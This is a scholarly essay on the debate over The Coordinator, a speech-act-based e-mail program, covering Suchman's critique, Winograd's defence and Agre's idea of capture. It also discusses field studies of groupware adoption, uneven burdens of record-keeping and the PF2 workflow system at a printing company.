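*On making explicit* (Lynch, 1994), one of the twelve commentaries, separated two claims that people had been making for The Coordinator. *Speech Acts and Voices* (Suchman, 1995) summarises the first as the claim that the program reveals a structure already implicit in what people do at work, and the second as the claim that it provides a structure to which an organisation can hold people.

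Recordings of people talking in other ways are evidence against the claim that talk already had this structure, but only weak evidence against the claim that introducing it would be useful. Similarly, the fact that drivers did not stop at red lights before traffic lights existed is not an argument against traffic lights.

Winograd needed only the practical claim, and most of his reply defends it. But he also repeated the designers' stronger claim that requests and commitments are implicit wherever people coordinate their actions, which is hard to accept given the evidence from conversation. The claim is true of the supervisor's "Alright?" and the clerk's "Okay," but Ruth's first question about the branch figures contained no hidden request that a menu could reveal, because she and Paul produced the request together.

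Suchman asks how people produce general formulations and make them effective on particular occasions, and who does so. She said it was a common misreading to take her to mean that every situation is unique and all generalisation therefore impossible, an argument that "obviously refutes itself". Schmidt quotes an earlier paper in which Suchman and Wynn say that their aim was "not to critique procedural formulations" but to draw attention to the work of applying them.

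Suchman herself relies on some broad generalisations. *Plans and Situated Actions* sets out turn-taking rules for conversation in general, drawn from research by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson. At each point where a speaker could stop, they may choose who talks next. If they don't, somebody else may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may go on. These rules settle only who speaks next and leave the participants to decide where the conversation goes, whereas the Coordinator's rules laid out the possible sequences of steps from the opening request to the end.

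Much of her objection is therefore compatible with keeping a list of promises, as long as readers don't mistake the list for an account of how the work got done. The accounting office's file could be a sound record of what the company had paid for but a poor guide to how the clerk had established it. Careful reading won't solve the problem of labelling too early, because early labelling affects what people say. If Ruth has to choose between making a request and sending a note that Paul may ignore, she may not ask about the figures at all, which would leave nothing in the record to interpret.

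Winograd would judge the categories by whether they helped people coordinate better. Suchman wrote that even if such a system proved effective, she would still ask whose interests the resulting order represented.

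## The objection that tracking commitments gives managers control

Suchman had raised the question of interests in September 1993, when she gave "Do Categories Have Politics?" at a European conference in Milan. She adapted the title from the political theorist Langdon Winner's question of whether artefacts have politics. She accepted that Winograd and Flores wanted to emancipate people, but argued that designers who build software on speech act theory take on "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions".

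### Hotrodders and soldiers

Suchman's argument about categories starts with a 1966 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks. He discussed a recording of teenagers talking about how their cars and clothes affected their chances of being stopped by the police. The teenagers had elaborate categories for cars and used them to judge other drivers. Sacks asked why they had developed these categories, and whether something was wrong with the existing terms.

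Sacks answered that "teenager" is a category adults apply to young people, while "hotrodder", which he called a revolutionary category, belongs to the young people themselves. They decide who counts as a hotrodder and what a hotrodder's car should look like.

Suchman asked the same question about computer scientists. Why would designers want to give office workers new ways to describe and judge what their colleagues do, when the workers already have elaborate ones? She concluded that people use categories to control those they categorise, and that anyone who refuses an imposed set or uses a different one is resisting.

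The example supports her less than it seems to, because hotrodders also enforce their standards on each other. A group can therefore use its own categories to discipline its members. She can still draw on Sacks's distinction between categories that a group produces and those that outsiders impose on it, and she relied on this more heavily in her later reply to critics.

She also drew on Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*. Foucault wrote that people in the seventeenth century saw a soldier as a man of honour whose bearing showed his character. In the eighteenth century, armies treated him as a body to train through exercise, down to the technique and speed of his movements. Foucault called such methods disciplines. Suchman thought The Coordinator treated talk in a similar way, because its designers had diagnosed a fault in how people communicated and built a machine to correct it.

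The designers did intend to train people, though an e-mail menu is much less strict than military drill. Suchman quotes Winograd and Flores as saying that people at work are "more or less blind" to the commitments they are making, and can therefore benefit from education. They write about workers as a teacher would about pupils, but the workers had not necessarily asked to be taught.

### The ledger and the established order

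Suchman called such programs "technologies of accountability", using "accountability" in two senses. The first comes from ethnomethodology, the study of how people make everyday activities orderly and recognisable, in which an action is accountable if other people can tell what it is. The second comes from bookkeeping, in which a ledger shows which accounts have been paid and which are outstanding.

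Without The Coordinator, if Ruth told Paul on Friday that he had promised her the report, they would have to argue from memory. With it, she could open a dated record of his promise. Suchman objected that a scheme of this kind replaces the "contested moral grounds" of commitment with standard categories. Paul can still say that he only agreed to try, or that Ruth had no right to ask, but Ruth now has a document to support her. Paul has one too, because the program also kept his warning on Wednesday that the branch figures were late.

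Such a record can also set a standard. Suchman (2011), in *Practice and its Overflows*, describes an airport schedule that staff used to organize their work as they went along, and that also prescribed what the work should achieve. Likewise, a complete-by date helps Ruth plan her meeting, but it also lets others call Paul late if he misses it.

Suchman's best-known charge is that two of the designers' statements somewhat contradict each other. Flores and colleagues offered the program as relief from a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but they also said they were designing mainly for settings where authority and obligation were stable. Suchman concluded that The Coordinator was "a tool for the reproduction of an established social order", rather than one people could use to create an order together.

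Both statements could be true. The accounting office Suchman studied had settled roles and explicit rules but had still lost a purchase order. People may know who can ask what of whom and still forget what they asked. But a program that works best where nobody disputes the lines of authority will mostly help the existing authority work better, so Suchman's conclusion holds in a milder form. Whether this is bad depends on the office. If staff can refuse unreasonable deadlines, the established order that the program reproduces includes that right.

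### The grandfather's shop

Winograd thought Suchman had cast managers as villains, consultants and computer scientists as their accomplices, and workers as innocent victims. But he accepted her comparison with a ledger and based his main defence on it.

His grandfather started a small business early in the twentieth century. He paid for purchases out of his pocket and put the takings back into it. This worked well enough with one or two employees, although he became a little more cautious about people pocketing money. As the business grew, he had to keep track of how much money came in and went out, and for what. The Internal Revenue Service also wanted more reliable records than his memory.

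Winograd argued that large organisations have the same difficulty with commitments as with accounting. A worldwide organisation with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers needs records that people can follow from far away. If every business invented its own accounting procedures, or each person in an office changed them at will, nobody could match one set of accounts with another or carry out a deal. In his view, bookkeeping makes whole kinds of cooperation possible. He compared such a structure to the rules of a game, which set out the available moves and let the players choose among them.

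This is a strong argument against the view that standard categories are oppressive in themselves, but it does not settle Suchman's question about who chooses the standard. The grandfather chose to keep books for his own business, apart from what the tax authorities required, but his employees did not have that choice.

Winograd also made three concessions, about fit, participation and the limits of any representation.

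He agreed that explicit labels suit some work better than others. He and his colleagues had been much more successful with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. Programs built on Lotus Notes had also worked well for handling hiring documents and meetings, where law and company policy had long required regular procedures. As a rule of thumb, he wrote, people tend to value explicit structure where they already use paper forms and inflexible data-processing programs, and to see it as an imposition where work has been relatively unstructured, as among people used to e-mail.

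This concession is larger than it may seem, because The Coordinator was an e-mail program, and by Winograd's own rule its designers had offered it to the people most likely to resent it. The hiring example supports his argument, however, because a record of how a company treats job applicants reproduces an established order, and the applicants may welcome the record.

Winograd agreed that designers can represent work successfully only with the help of the people who do it. Action Technologies was by then selling a graphical tool that let people see and help compose their organisation's workflows without understanding the underlying technology. He admitted that this might not be participatory design in every sense. The participants could help decide who should ask whom for what, but they started from a framework that already divided work into requests, commitments and declarations of completion.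 If they thought this was the wrong way to describe their work, the tool would not have helped them much.

Finally, Winograd conceded that no representation conveys everything that matters to the people involved, and he called it "a dangerous form of blindness" to think otherwise. Suchman had compared The Coordinator's categories to a system that trained painters to follow a simple scheme of primary colours. Winograd answered that nobody complains that Mozart's music suffered from the tonal conventions he followed. But those conventions came from other musicians, whereas most of the program's users had no part in devising its categories.

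### The commentaries

Suchman's response appeared in *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, in the same issue as the twelve commentaries on the debate. One of the most serious criticisms was that she had relied on two texts by the designers, the 1986 book and the 1988 paper, and had not studied anyone using the program. Richard Harper called this a missed opportunity.

Suchman agreed that she had not set out to do such a study, but replied that what designers say about their products is also open to criticism. It is one of several things to examine, along with how far the designers' assumptions are built into the product, how they designed it, and what people do with it.

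That is a reasonable defence of reading the texts, but it limits what Suchman can claim. The texts are good evidence that the designers thought office staff needed to learn to communicate better. They can't show that managers gained control over anyone. Her original paper briefly cites field reports that users adopted some features and ignored others. If so, the program disciplined users fairly loosely in those offices.

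Giorgio De Michelis complained that Suchman had confined the discussion to an early stage and ignored later work. He and Harper also thought she seemed to be attacking Winograd and Flores personally. Suchman apologised for any excesses in her writing and called Winograd a role model for thoughtful design. She said she had chosen the early texts because they established the language/action perspective and people still cited them. But she would not accept that every position in the debate could be reconciled, and she considered the perspective's basic premises incompatible with her own values.

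Randall (1994), in *A comment on Lucy Suchman's "do categories have politics?"*, objected to Suchman's use of Sacks. For Sacks, categorising is something people observably do, and Randall thought turning this into a theory of social control was a massive misreading. Suchman's paper had included a comparison with missionaries who banned native names, and Randall asked whether the new names or the ban cut later generations off from their past. Suchman answered, "Both", although she said she was undecided about how far an artefact's design shapes what people do with it.

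Randall's question matters to employers because making the software optional would avoid the harm only if all of it came from compulsion. Ruth's difficulty with hints supports Suchman's view that the categories also do harm. Even if she and Paul both chose to use The Coordinator, he could still take her free-form note as a sign that she was not making a request.

King (1994) suggested in *SimLanguage* that Suchman was really troubled by putting speech acts into writing. She replied that the distinction between describing and prescribing mattered more to her. But her own comparison with a ledger depends on writing. If Paul had only said "okay" in the corridor, Ruth would have had no record to open on Friday.

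Bill Curtis expected people to judge coordination technologies mainly on performance, not politics. He thought The Coordinator's benefit was that it quickly turned conversation into orderly action. Suchman replied that somebody has to decide what counts as good performance, and that people in an organisation want different things. Her case centred on who gets to define the categories, and who or what gets categorised. She thought The Coordinator's categories reflected managers' concerns. She didn't consider this oppressive in itself, but she objected to presenting those concerns as universal, because it made everyone else's invisible.

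Suppose an office wanted to judge how well it had handled Ruth's report. Her manager might ask how long it took, Paul might ask how often people gave him only three days' notice, and the branch staff might ask how many evenings they had spent looking for figures. The manager could find an answer in the program's dates, and so could Paul with a little work, but the branch staff could not if Paul had dealt with them by telephone. So the same categories could help some employees while leaving others out altogether.

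Orlikowski (1995), in *Categories*, argued that categories may constrain or enable people, and that only an empirical study of the categories, the setting and the people can show which. Suchman agreed, which makes part of her objection testable. A study could show whose position improved after an office adopted The Coordinator, even if it could not settle whose should. Curtis granted that explicit records can't make commitments sound if the organisation's process for making them lacks integrity.

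Suchman also wanted designers to notice whom they were not hearing from. She was looking for ways to work with groups such as the Service Employees International Union, which represented people who did the everyday work. *Located accountabilities in technology production* (Suchman, 2002) later contrasted "located accountability" with designing as if from nowhere.

### How capture differs from watching

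In *Accountability and discipline* (1994), the computer scientist Philip Agre called for more study of the institutions that surround such systems. His *Surveillance and capture*, published the same year, gives a more exact account of how work changes when people reorganise it for a computer. It contrasts two models of privacy. People who think in terms of surveillance use visual metaphors, such as Big Brother watching, and have the secret police in mind. Agre's alternative, capture, takes its metaphors from language. It means reorganising an activity so that a computer can record it in a fixed vocabulary.

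The Coordinator collected information by changing how Paul worked. He openly chose "Promise" when he answered Ruth, and nobody had to watch him. A hidden camera, by contrast, would record him without changing how he worked.

The two models therefore suggest different remedies. If the trouble is that too many people can see Paul's record, the company can restrict access to it. But this would not help if the trouble is that he has to describe his work in terms that don't suit it.

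Capture and surveillance overlap in practice. Cohen argues in *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure* that it is misleading to think of surveillance as passive observation, because it also produces categories and norms. Captured records can also be used for surveillance later.

*Changing Places* (Agre, 2001) divides capture into five stages and illustrates several of them with a library. The table gives the library example for the remaining stages and adds The Coordinator.

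| Stage | In a library | In The Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis: reduce the activity to basic things and actions | Patrons and books; checking out, returning and declaring missing | Requesters, promisers and dates; requesting, promising, declining and reporting completion |
| Articulation: write a grammar of the permitted sequences | A patron can return a book only after checking it out | A recipient can decline a request before promising, but afterwards has to cancel |
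| Imposition: get people to act in ways that fit the grammar | A theft detector and a guard near the door | Users have to choose a menu item to send a message |
| Instrumentation: install the means of recording | Bar codes, which staff scan for each transaction | The program stores each menu choice with its date |
| Elaboration: use the accumulated records for other purposes | Deciding which books to buy, or finding out what someone reads | Reminding people what they owe, or counting the promises each employee has missed |

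Agre uses "grammar" as formal language theory does, to mean a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence. The Coordinator's state machine was a grammar in this sense. Agre points out that an activity is easy to record when people do all of it through a computer, because the grammar matches the commands they give. Coordinator users made the record by answering their mail, whereas a library has to add bar codes to its books.

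Elaboration is the hardest stage for users to judge in advance. Agre lists surveillance, marketing, advice, performance evaluation and quality control among the possible uses, and says they can be good or bad. Paul might label his messages carefully to help Ruth plan her week, then find two years later that a new manager is using the labels to assess him.

Capture also makes extra work for people from the start. They may have to fill in forms, swipe cards or communicate in a controlled vocabulary. They may balk at the effort, do their main work less well because of it, or use the system superficially. Agre describes a trade-off in which a system that imposes more structure can do more for people but takes more effort to use. His example is software for recording the reasons behind design decisions. Dividing the reasoning into very small units makes the record easier to search, but engineers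 may spend so long entering them that the design work slows down.

A designer might try to avoid the trade-off by having the computer guess. Agre discusses a display that used a camera to detect when passers-by glanced at it, and took a glance as a sign of interest in the topic on the screen. A wrong guess did little harm, but people who tried the display wanted clearer cues so that they could control it. Once they realised that it responded to their heads, they began to treat their head movements as commands. Agre argues more generally that guesses become a problem as soon as the system's choices matter to users.

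The same thing could happen with promises. If a program had to guess whether Paul's "I'll see what I can do" was a promise, it might record a commitment he didn't think he had made. If he knew such guesses counted, he would probably start wording his messages to suit the program, even though he no longer had to choose from a menu.

Agre cautions in *Internet Research* that ideas built into computers do not automatically carry over into what their users do. People in each setting use computers in their own way, although a computer's design still influences its use. The stages show where an organisation could gain control over its staff, but not how often it does.

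### Promises and payments

Agre gives double-entry bookkeeping as an example of instrumentation. It imposes a grammar on the handling of money and requires records that somebody can audit later. Bookkeeping, Winograd's example of cooperation, is therefore also an example of capture. This seems right, because the same books can help people trade with strangers and help an employer catch a dishonest cashier. The analogy with The Coordinator depends on how similar the software's records are to financial accounts.

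One difference is who can see the records. The grandfather's books were about his own business, and he could read all of them. In Version 1.5 of The Coordinator, each person's computer kept a copy of that person's conversations, so Ruth's manager would not automatically see what Paul owed her. This makes the program look less like a tool of central control than Suchman's language suggests. But a manager who made requests of twelve people would have a list of what all twelve owed him, while each of them saw only their own part. An employer could also ask staff to copy their managers on every request.

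The program also let employees make requests of their managers, and it recorded the promises that managers broke. This is formally more equal than the shop, where employees kept no records on the owner, but it helps only employees who feel able to ask their manager for something and send a reminder when it is late.

The two kinds of record also differ in how people can check them. A double-entry bookkeeper enters every transaction in at least two accounts, and the totals have to balance, which exposes some errors. An auditor can also compare the books with bank statements and receipts. Comparing Ruth's copy of a conversation with Paul's might have revealed a lost message, but it would not have shown whether his report was good enough.

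Only Ruth could decide whether to accept the report, and if she rejected it unfairly, the program gave Paul no way to take the dispute to someone else. A company could have asked a person outside the program to settle such disputes. Winograd's analogy would be stronger if the program had included something like an auditor, or at least a way for Paul to mark the record as disputed.

The biggest difference is that a payment is a finished event with a definite amount, while a promise concerns the future, and the two people may disagree about what would fulfil it. Suchman's version of the analogy handles this better because her ledger includes outstanding accounts, and Paul does owe Ruth a report much as a customer owes a shop money. But a customer who owes £100 can settle the debt by paying £100, whereas Ruth can object, perhaps rightly, that the report Paul delivers isn't the kind she had in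 mind.

A shopkeeper can also add up his unpaid bills and get a meaningful total, because a pound on one bill is worth the same as a pound on another. A manager could count Paul's missed promises, but a forgotten phone call and a late financial report would each count as one. The manager couldn't tell from the total which promises Paul had felt free to refuse, or which he had missed because somebody else let him down. The simplest way for Paul to improve the total would be to promise less.

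## What happened in offices that used it, and who did the extra work

Few researchers studied offices that used The Coordinator. The evidence comes from a small number of sites and early versions of the program. They collected it mostly through interviews and without comparison groups, so we can't tell how the same offices would have managed with ordinary e-mail.

Part of the reason is that such studies are hard to do. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, is the study of software for groups), pointed out that in an hour an observer can see much of what someone does with a spreadsheet, while a group's use of a program develops over days or weeks. The outcome also depends on who is in the group, what training they get, whether managers back the program and how much the vendor helps after the sale. Grudin thought it would be easier to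 establish that a product had succeeded or failed than why.

Pinelle and Gutwin's *A Review of Groupware Evaluations* covers 45 papers that introduced or evaluated a system at the main CSCW conference between 1990 and 1998. Almost a third of the systems had not been formally evaluated, and only about a quarter of the papers included a formal evaluation in a real workplace.

### The studies of The Coordinator

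In 1986, Bonnie Johnson, Geraldine Weaver and three colleagues presented an early study, *Using a computer-based tool to support collaboration*, as a field experiment (listed in the computer science bibliography dblp). They worked with a program older than version 1.5, the version whose menus and rules the designers later published.

In 1988 Carasik and Grantham described a rejection of The Coordinator. According to Grudin, they attributed it largely to the effort of learning the program. This complaint is more ordinary than those of Suchman and the conversation analysts, and people might make it about any difficult software. But the theory may still share the blame, because it was part of what users had to learn. A newcomer looking at the "Answer" menu had to work out how "Commit-to-commit" differed from "Promise", and why "Acknowledge" was not a way of agreeing.

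Bullen and Bennett's *Groupware in practice* (1990) was a broader study of groups using several commercial products. Kling and Dunlop summarise its mixed results in *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* (1992). Every product was advertised with many other features, but people often said they valued electronic mail most, and they did not use even that to full advantage. Many groups found the other features hard to use routinely or not worth the effort.

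The designers reported that organisations used The Coordinator every day, but the program handled a company's mail as well as its promises, so an office could run it daily for years and hardly look at the lists of what people owed. Suchman's remark that users adopted some features and ignored others suggests that this happened in places. The best sign that people did use the tracking is that, according to the designers, experienced users nearly always filled in at least one date on a request. However, people who disliked the program had presumably stopped using it before they became experienced.

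Bullen and Bennett also found that many groups slowly learned they would have to reorganise their work to get the most from the software. The groups that performed best were not always the most computerised, but their members and managers had worked hard to create settings with "clear elevating goals" that supported and rewarded commitment. This makes it hard to credit a group's success to the software. A group that already takes its promises seriously may do well with The Coordinator, but it might have done about as well with a simpler tool, such as a whiteboard.

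### Change orders and a research laboratory

The designers' own reports are more favourable, though Winograd described a disappointment at a telecommunications laboratory as well as a success with a manufacturer's engineering change orders. An engineering change order is a formal instruction to alter the design of a product or part. People in several departments usually have to assess, approve and act on it, and a factory that loses track of one may go on making the old part.

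Winograd's rule of thumb about paper forms applies here. A program that tracks change orders can replace some of the factory's paperwork, but for the researchers, each label added work to what they already did by e-mail or by talking in the corridor.

That explanation is plausible, but the two sites probably differed in other ways too. Factory staff probably had more settled roles than researchers and less freedom to refuse software they disliked. Winograd gives no figures for either site and does not say who judged the success. He was also writing about The Coordinator together with the workflow products that came after it, so some of the success may have come from a later program. Overall, he concluded that the software helped people prevent or cope with some kinds of breakdown but could create others.

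### Who keeps the calendar

Jonathan Grudin, then at the research consortium MCC in Texas, argued that group software tends to fail when some people have to do extra work and others get the benefit. This explanation does not depend on speech acts. His main example was automatic meeting scheduling in electronic calendars.

To schedule a meeting, someone enters the participants' names, and the program searches their calendars for a time when everyone is free and notifies them. This works only if all of them keep their calendars on the computer. Grudin drew on research by Ehrlich, who found that mainly managers and executives kept their calendars this way, and that their secretaries played a critical role in it.

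Suppose a manager uses the feature to call a meeting with six of her staff, who write their appointments on paper. The program finds six empty calendars, treats everyone as free all week, and picks a time when two of them are seeing customers. Scheduling a meeting of managers, who do keep calendars, may also be a problem, because an empty hour in a manager's day is often not free. Ehrlich reported that booking such an hour without permission could make a manager reject the whole system.

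Group calendars helped whoever called the meeting, usually a manager, and made more work for subordinates who had no other use for an electronic calendar. Kling (1991), in *Cooperation and Control in Computer Supported Work*, cites Bullen and Bennett's finding that people rarely used group calendars, even where companies had widely adopted the office systems that included them. He agreed with Grudin that most professionals would not keep inconveniencing themselves to help their manager's secretary schedule meetings.

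Grudin thought companies kept building such features because the managers who decide what to develop are good at judging what would help people like themselves, but much worse at noticing what everyone else would have to do. Kling adds that managers were also likely to approve the purchase.

Grudin imagines a program that takes an hour a week from every member of a group and saves one person an hour. The group loses time overall, but he asks whether the program might still be worth using if that person is the vice president for research and development. A company might reasonably decide that it is, but it would then have to persuade the others, reward them or order them to do the work, and companies seldom go to that trouble for a minor piece of software.

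Some people did eventually do the extra work. At Boeing, managers and their administrators had shared online calendars for years while other employees adopted them slowly. That changed in the late 1990s, when the company committed to a digital future in which everybody would need access. An organisation can therefore overcome the obstacle of an uneven burden if it cares enough about the result.

### The burden in The Coordinator

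None of these researchers measured the extra work The Coordinator created, so the comparison has to rest on how the program worked. With its menus, neither Ruth nor Paul had to type much. Paul's greater effort was in deciding what he was willing to commit to, and in remembering to record in the program a report that he might otherwise have just left on Ruth's desk.

Paul got something in return, since the program listed his promises and reminded him of them. Ruth probably got more, because she could see what he owed her without asking. If they make requests of each other about equally often, the difference evens out. Grudin makes a similar point about recorded voice messages, which are quick to make but slow to listen to, because the listener can't skim them. He thought people would accept that burden when they all spoke and listened about equally.

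In a department where one manager makes most of the requests, her staff do nearly all the extra work of promising and reporting. She has more to gain from a firm date than they do, especially if they would have done the work anyway.

Grudin names electronic mail as an exception to his rule, because its users generally share the benefits and burdens equally. The Coordinator's designers started from electronic mail and added labels, dates and reports of completion. These additions may have kept the balance in an office of equals, but in a hierarchy they may have made electronic mail less fair to its users.

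### When some people stay out

Grudin returned to the subject in 1994 with a longer list of problems in *Groupware and Social Dynamics*. One is that most group software is useful only if a high proportion of the group uses it. People in an office can choose different word processors without much harm, but one or two people who ignore a meeting scheduler or a project management system can spoil it for the rest.

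A program can fail even when its benefits equal the work it requires, because early users do the work before enough colleagues have joined to produce the benefits, and they may give up before then. Grudin also describes a model by Markus and Connolly, a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which a group shares a database that members update only if they choose to. As long as somebody updates it, each member does best by reading it and contributing nothing. If they all do this, nobody updates it, and everyone is worse off than if they had all contributed.

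The Coordinator was vulnerable to the first of these problems. If half of Paul's colleagues telephone their requests, his list of promises in the program covers only half of what he owes, so he has to keep another list on paper. Once that list is complete, he has little reason to maintain the one on the computer. When he stops answering in the program, Ruth's lists become less reliable too, and she may go back to the telephone herself.

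Managers can sometimes get people to use a system by removing the alternatives. Grudin describes an organisation whose voice messaging system failed at first because callers got discouraged when the people they called didn't use it. Senior managers then removed the receptionists who had been taking messages. People started using the system, and some who had initially disliked it came to appreciate it. This example weakens the case against compulsion, but leaving a voice message is much less demanding than making a labelled promise. A company that removes the alternatives will also never learn whether people would have chosen the new system.

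Developers worked for ten years on tracking software for a naval vessel, mainly to help the commanding officer and department heads run the ship. The navy eventually replaced it with a system that had no management features, partly because it was difficult to get everyone to use the original. Grudin describes the same weakness in project management programs, where the project manager benefits most and the other members have to enter information that they would not normally keep on a computer.

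He doubted that designers could easily reduce this work, because they naturally try to please the main beneficiary first. He thought it more promising to design a way of working along with the software, so that everyone gets something back. In one meeting system, whoever called a meeting had to make a specific commitment to act on participants' contributions. An office could have used The Coordinator this way, with managers making recorded promises to their staff in return for the promises they collected.

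Kling and Dunlop describe a case in which the information went to the people doing the work. A computer system in a paper plant let operators see, for the first time as they worked, the cost of the batches they were making, including chemicals. Many operators valued the figures and experimented with their controls, and they significantly reduced the cost of making paper. Kling and Dunlop had reservations about how the plant implemented the system, but the operators' interest suggests that workers do not object to records as such and may welcome ones that help them do their jobs.

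### Records that could be used against people

The risk of blame, like extra effort, falls unevenly. Kling considered software that would record the discussions behind a design, including the options a team had rejected. The record could save later developers a good deal of trouble, but if the design failed, it would also contain strong evidence that the designers had turned down what now looked like the obvious choice. Kling thought many professionals who liked the idea of shared minds would balk at "shared blame", and asked whether they would be irrational to do so.

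Kling criticised the CSCW field for avoiding this subject. Its researchers described work in words such as "cooperation" and "collaboration", and tended to test their systems in universities and industrial laboratories, where people were used to compromising with each other. He observed that even prisoners in a chain gang cooperate with their guards in some ways, but they would not be in chains if the relationship were mainly cooperative. Most offices fall somewhere between these two settings, and the same two people may be helpful, competitive and wary with each other in a single week.

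Grudin describes a work management system that automatically sent requests to any employee who reported a "priority problem", requiring progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. The system detected this and alerted the administrator, who complained. The employees then wrote a program that periodically opened files and changed their dates. The files passed the automatic monitoring, but the record was useless to the company, which eventually removed the system.

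These employees wanted to keep their problems away from the chief executive, not just to avoid effort, since writing a program to fool the monitor was also work. Managers can have similar reasons to avoid a record. Another group considered a program that would store the issues, arguments and counter-arguments behind its decisions, but dropped the plan because its manager wanted the group to project a strong sense of consensus and preferred no permanent record of who had disagreed.

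### Lotus Notes in a consultancy

Lotus Notes let people in an organisation share databases of documents and discussions. Unlike The Coordinator, it did not require them to label a message as a request or a promise. In 1992 Wanda Orlikowski published *Learning from notes*, a study of the introduction of Notes in a consultancy that did not reward people for sharing what they knew.

Consultants in such a firm have a reason to hesitate before adding to the shared database. Writing up a solution takes their time, while the colleagues who read it get the benefit. If the firm promotes people for what they individually know and deliver, the writer also gives up an advantage over colleagues competing for the same promotion. Better search or an easier interface would not change these incentives, although credit for useful contributions might.

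*Helping CSCW Applications Succeed* (Okamura, Orlikowski and colleagues, 1994) classes the findings of Orlikowski's earlier work, and those of Bullen and Bennett, as structural and cultural problems in fitting group software into the way people work. It adds a case in which such software was relatively successful, and suggests that an intervention in the organisation helped with some of the problems earlier researchers had described. So these problems need not make the software fail, but somebody may have to work on the organisation as well as install the program.

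### Four explanations compared

People have blamed The Coordinator's difficulties on a wrong theory of language, managerial control, an uneven split of the extra work, and poor software and training. These explanations lead to different expectations, which the table compares with the evidence.

| Main cause of the trouble | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong theory | Trouble wherever people label requests and promises, and less trouble with group software that has no such labels | Labelled workflows did well for change orders and hiring; calendars and Notes had trouble without the labels |
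| Managerial control | Most resistance where superiors can use the record against people, and attempts to mislead the system | A clear case with another work management system, but none in the accounts of The Coordinator |
| Uneven burden | Similar failures in unrelated products, and better results where people share the benefits or already have to keep records | Broadly as expected across group software, but nobody measured the burden in The Coordinator |
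| Poor software and training | Better results with training, easier menus and later versions | Carasik and Grantham's account fits, as do the groups that found features hard to use |

The evidence counts most strongly against the claim that speech-act theory was the main cause of the resistance. Lotus Notes ran into trouble without speech-act labels at the consultancy Orlikowski studied, while Winograd reports that Notes with labelled workflows added was successful for handling hiring documents and meetings. The comparison is far from clean, because the organisations were different and Winograd had helped develop the approach he was judging. But if the labels were the main problem, we would expect the opposite results.

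A narrower version of the objection still holds. Ljungberg and Holm place office procedures on a scale from free conversation to ceremonies such as weddings, where rules fix nearly every move, and argue that the designers' diagram suits only the more predetermined end. Change orders and hiring are closer to that end than researchers' daily talk is, so the labels may have failed in the laboratory because they did not fit the way people talked there. This would also explain complaints that have little to do with effort, such as that "Request" sounds cold.

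The change-order result doesn't fit the control explanation well either. Factory staff probably had less autonomy than researchers, and their records mattered more to managers, so we might expect them to resist more. They may have resisted less because they were used to this kind of control, or because they had no choice. A company may well call a system successful if everybody uses it, whatever they think of it, so we can't tell from Winograd's report whether staff liked the software or put up with it.

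Training is also hard to separate from burden. Grudin counts learning a program as part of the work it imposes, and cites the rejection that Carasik and Grantham studied as an example. Kling and Dunlop show why companies gave so little help with learning software. An organisation might spend $500 in working time for a professional to learn a $150 package, and many managers thought training and advice were too expensive. Kling and Dunlop also mention managers who called their secretaries' new systems "super typewriters" and wrongly assumed that nobody would need special training.

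Learning the software takes effort mostly at the start, so if that was the main obstacle, people who got through the first few months should have used the tracking more and more. Recording promises takes effort every day. If that was the obstacle, people would have learned the menus and then gradually stopped using them, beginning with those who received many requests and made few. To tell which it was, somebody would have had to follow the same office for about a year and note who was still labelling their messages at the end.

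Of the four explanations, the uneven burden covers the widest range of cases. It accounts for the success of e-mail, the failure of automatic scheduling and the navy's preference for a system without management features, and it fits the contrast between the factory and the laboratory. That breadth is also a reason for caution, because almost any abandoned program can be described afterwards as more trouble than it was worth to its users. Grudin himself wrote that nobody could reliably predict success or failure. His argument is most useful when applied in advance to identify who will keep the records and who will read them. With The Coordinator, this would have varied between offices, and even between two people in the same office, depending on how often each made requests.

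## Whether a structured record can bend to real work

*Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) examines three of a British printing company's shops during the first year of a contract with a government customer. The contract required a record, which the printers kept and the customer read. The paper calls the company Establishment Printers and the customer the Department. Establishment Printers employed more than 2,000 people and had recently taken over the Department's printing.

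The contract required the company to record its work, as it happened, in a computer system that the researchers call PF2. At monthly audit meetings, the Department could inspect PF2 reports to check that it was getting the service it paid for. Users of PF2 didn't have to label messages or make promises, so speech act theory can't explain the trouble the system caused.

Office staff registered each job in PF2's database with its customer, its deadline and the processes it would go through, such as copying and binding. When an operator started a process, she entered her name and the job number on a shop-floor keypad. When she finished, she entered both again, along with the materials she had used and any waste.

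### Keeping the work moving

The printers already had their own ways of getting jobs through the shop. Each job travelled in a see-through jacket with its docket, a copy of the order. Staff sorted the in-trays by delivery date, but operators rarely followed that sequence strictly. Someone on a digital machine would look for a job of several thousand plain copies, set it running, and scan the next few jobs while it printed. A colleague could take over at lunch. Operators could tell from a change in pitch that a machine was running out of paper, and whoever was nearby would refill it. At one site a window separated the shop floor from the customer counter, where Mary worked. An operator with too much to do could look up at her and, if she nodded, pass her a job.

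The printers also "jumped the gun", as the researchers call it. They might print the covers for a customer's regular monthly report before the contents arrived. Customers sometimes phoned in an order, and the office filled in the form afterwards.

PF2 could not represent much of this. Operators could not record work on a job until it had a number. PF2 also allowed each operator only one process at a time, so someone who had started a long copying job could not log the scanning she did meanwhile. The company particularly wanted to bill for scanning because it took so much labour. If three people shared a job, they had to agree which of them would appear to have done it, and the other two might look idle. Anyone who covered for a colleague at lunch had to pose as that colleague in the system, which erased the lunch break from the record.

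Logging the work took time too. A job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes to enter, and an operator might handle tens of jobs a day. A job of two copies took about as long to record as a job of twenty thousand.

The London shop tried to manage with PF2's existing features. The "labour charge" let operators add a piece of work after finishing it, but they had to note the start time themselves. The "gang job" let them enter several small jobs together. PF2 then divided the total time and materials equally among the jobs, so the records for a two-copy job and a two-hundred-copy job would be identical, and a job printed only on white paper might show 0.09 sheets of blue. Staff could use the gang job only when several very similar jobs happened to arrive together.

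The two northern shops stopped using the keypads. Operators wrote what they had done on the dockets, and at the end of the day or the next morning one administrator typed it all into PF2. The Department still got an account of what it was paying for, but the managers gave up the live view of the shop floor that PF2 was meant to give them.

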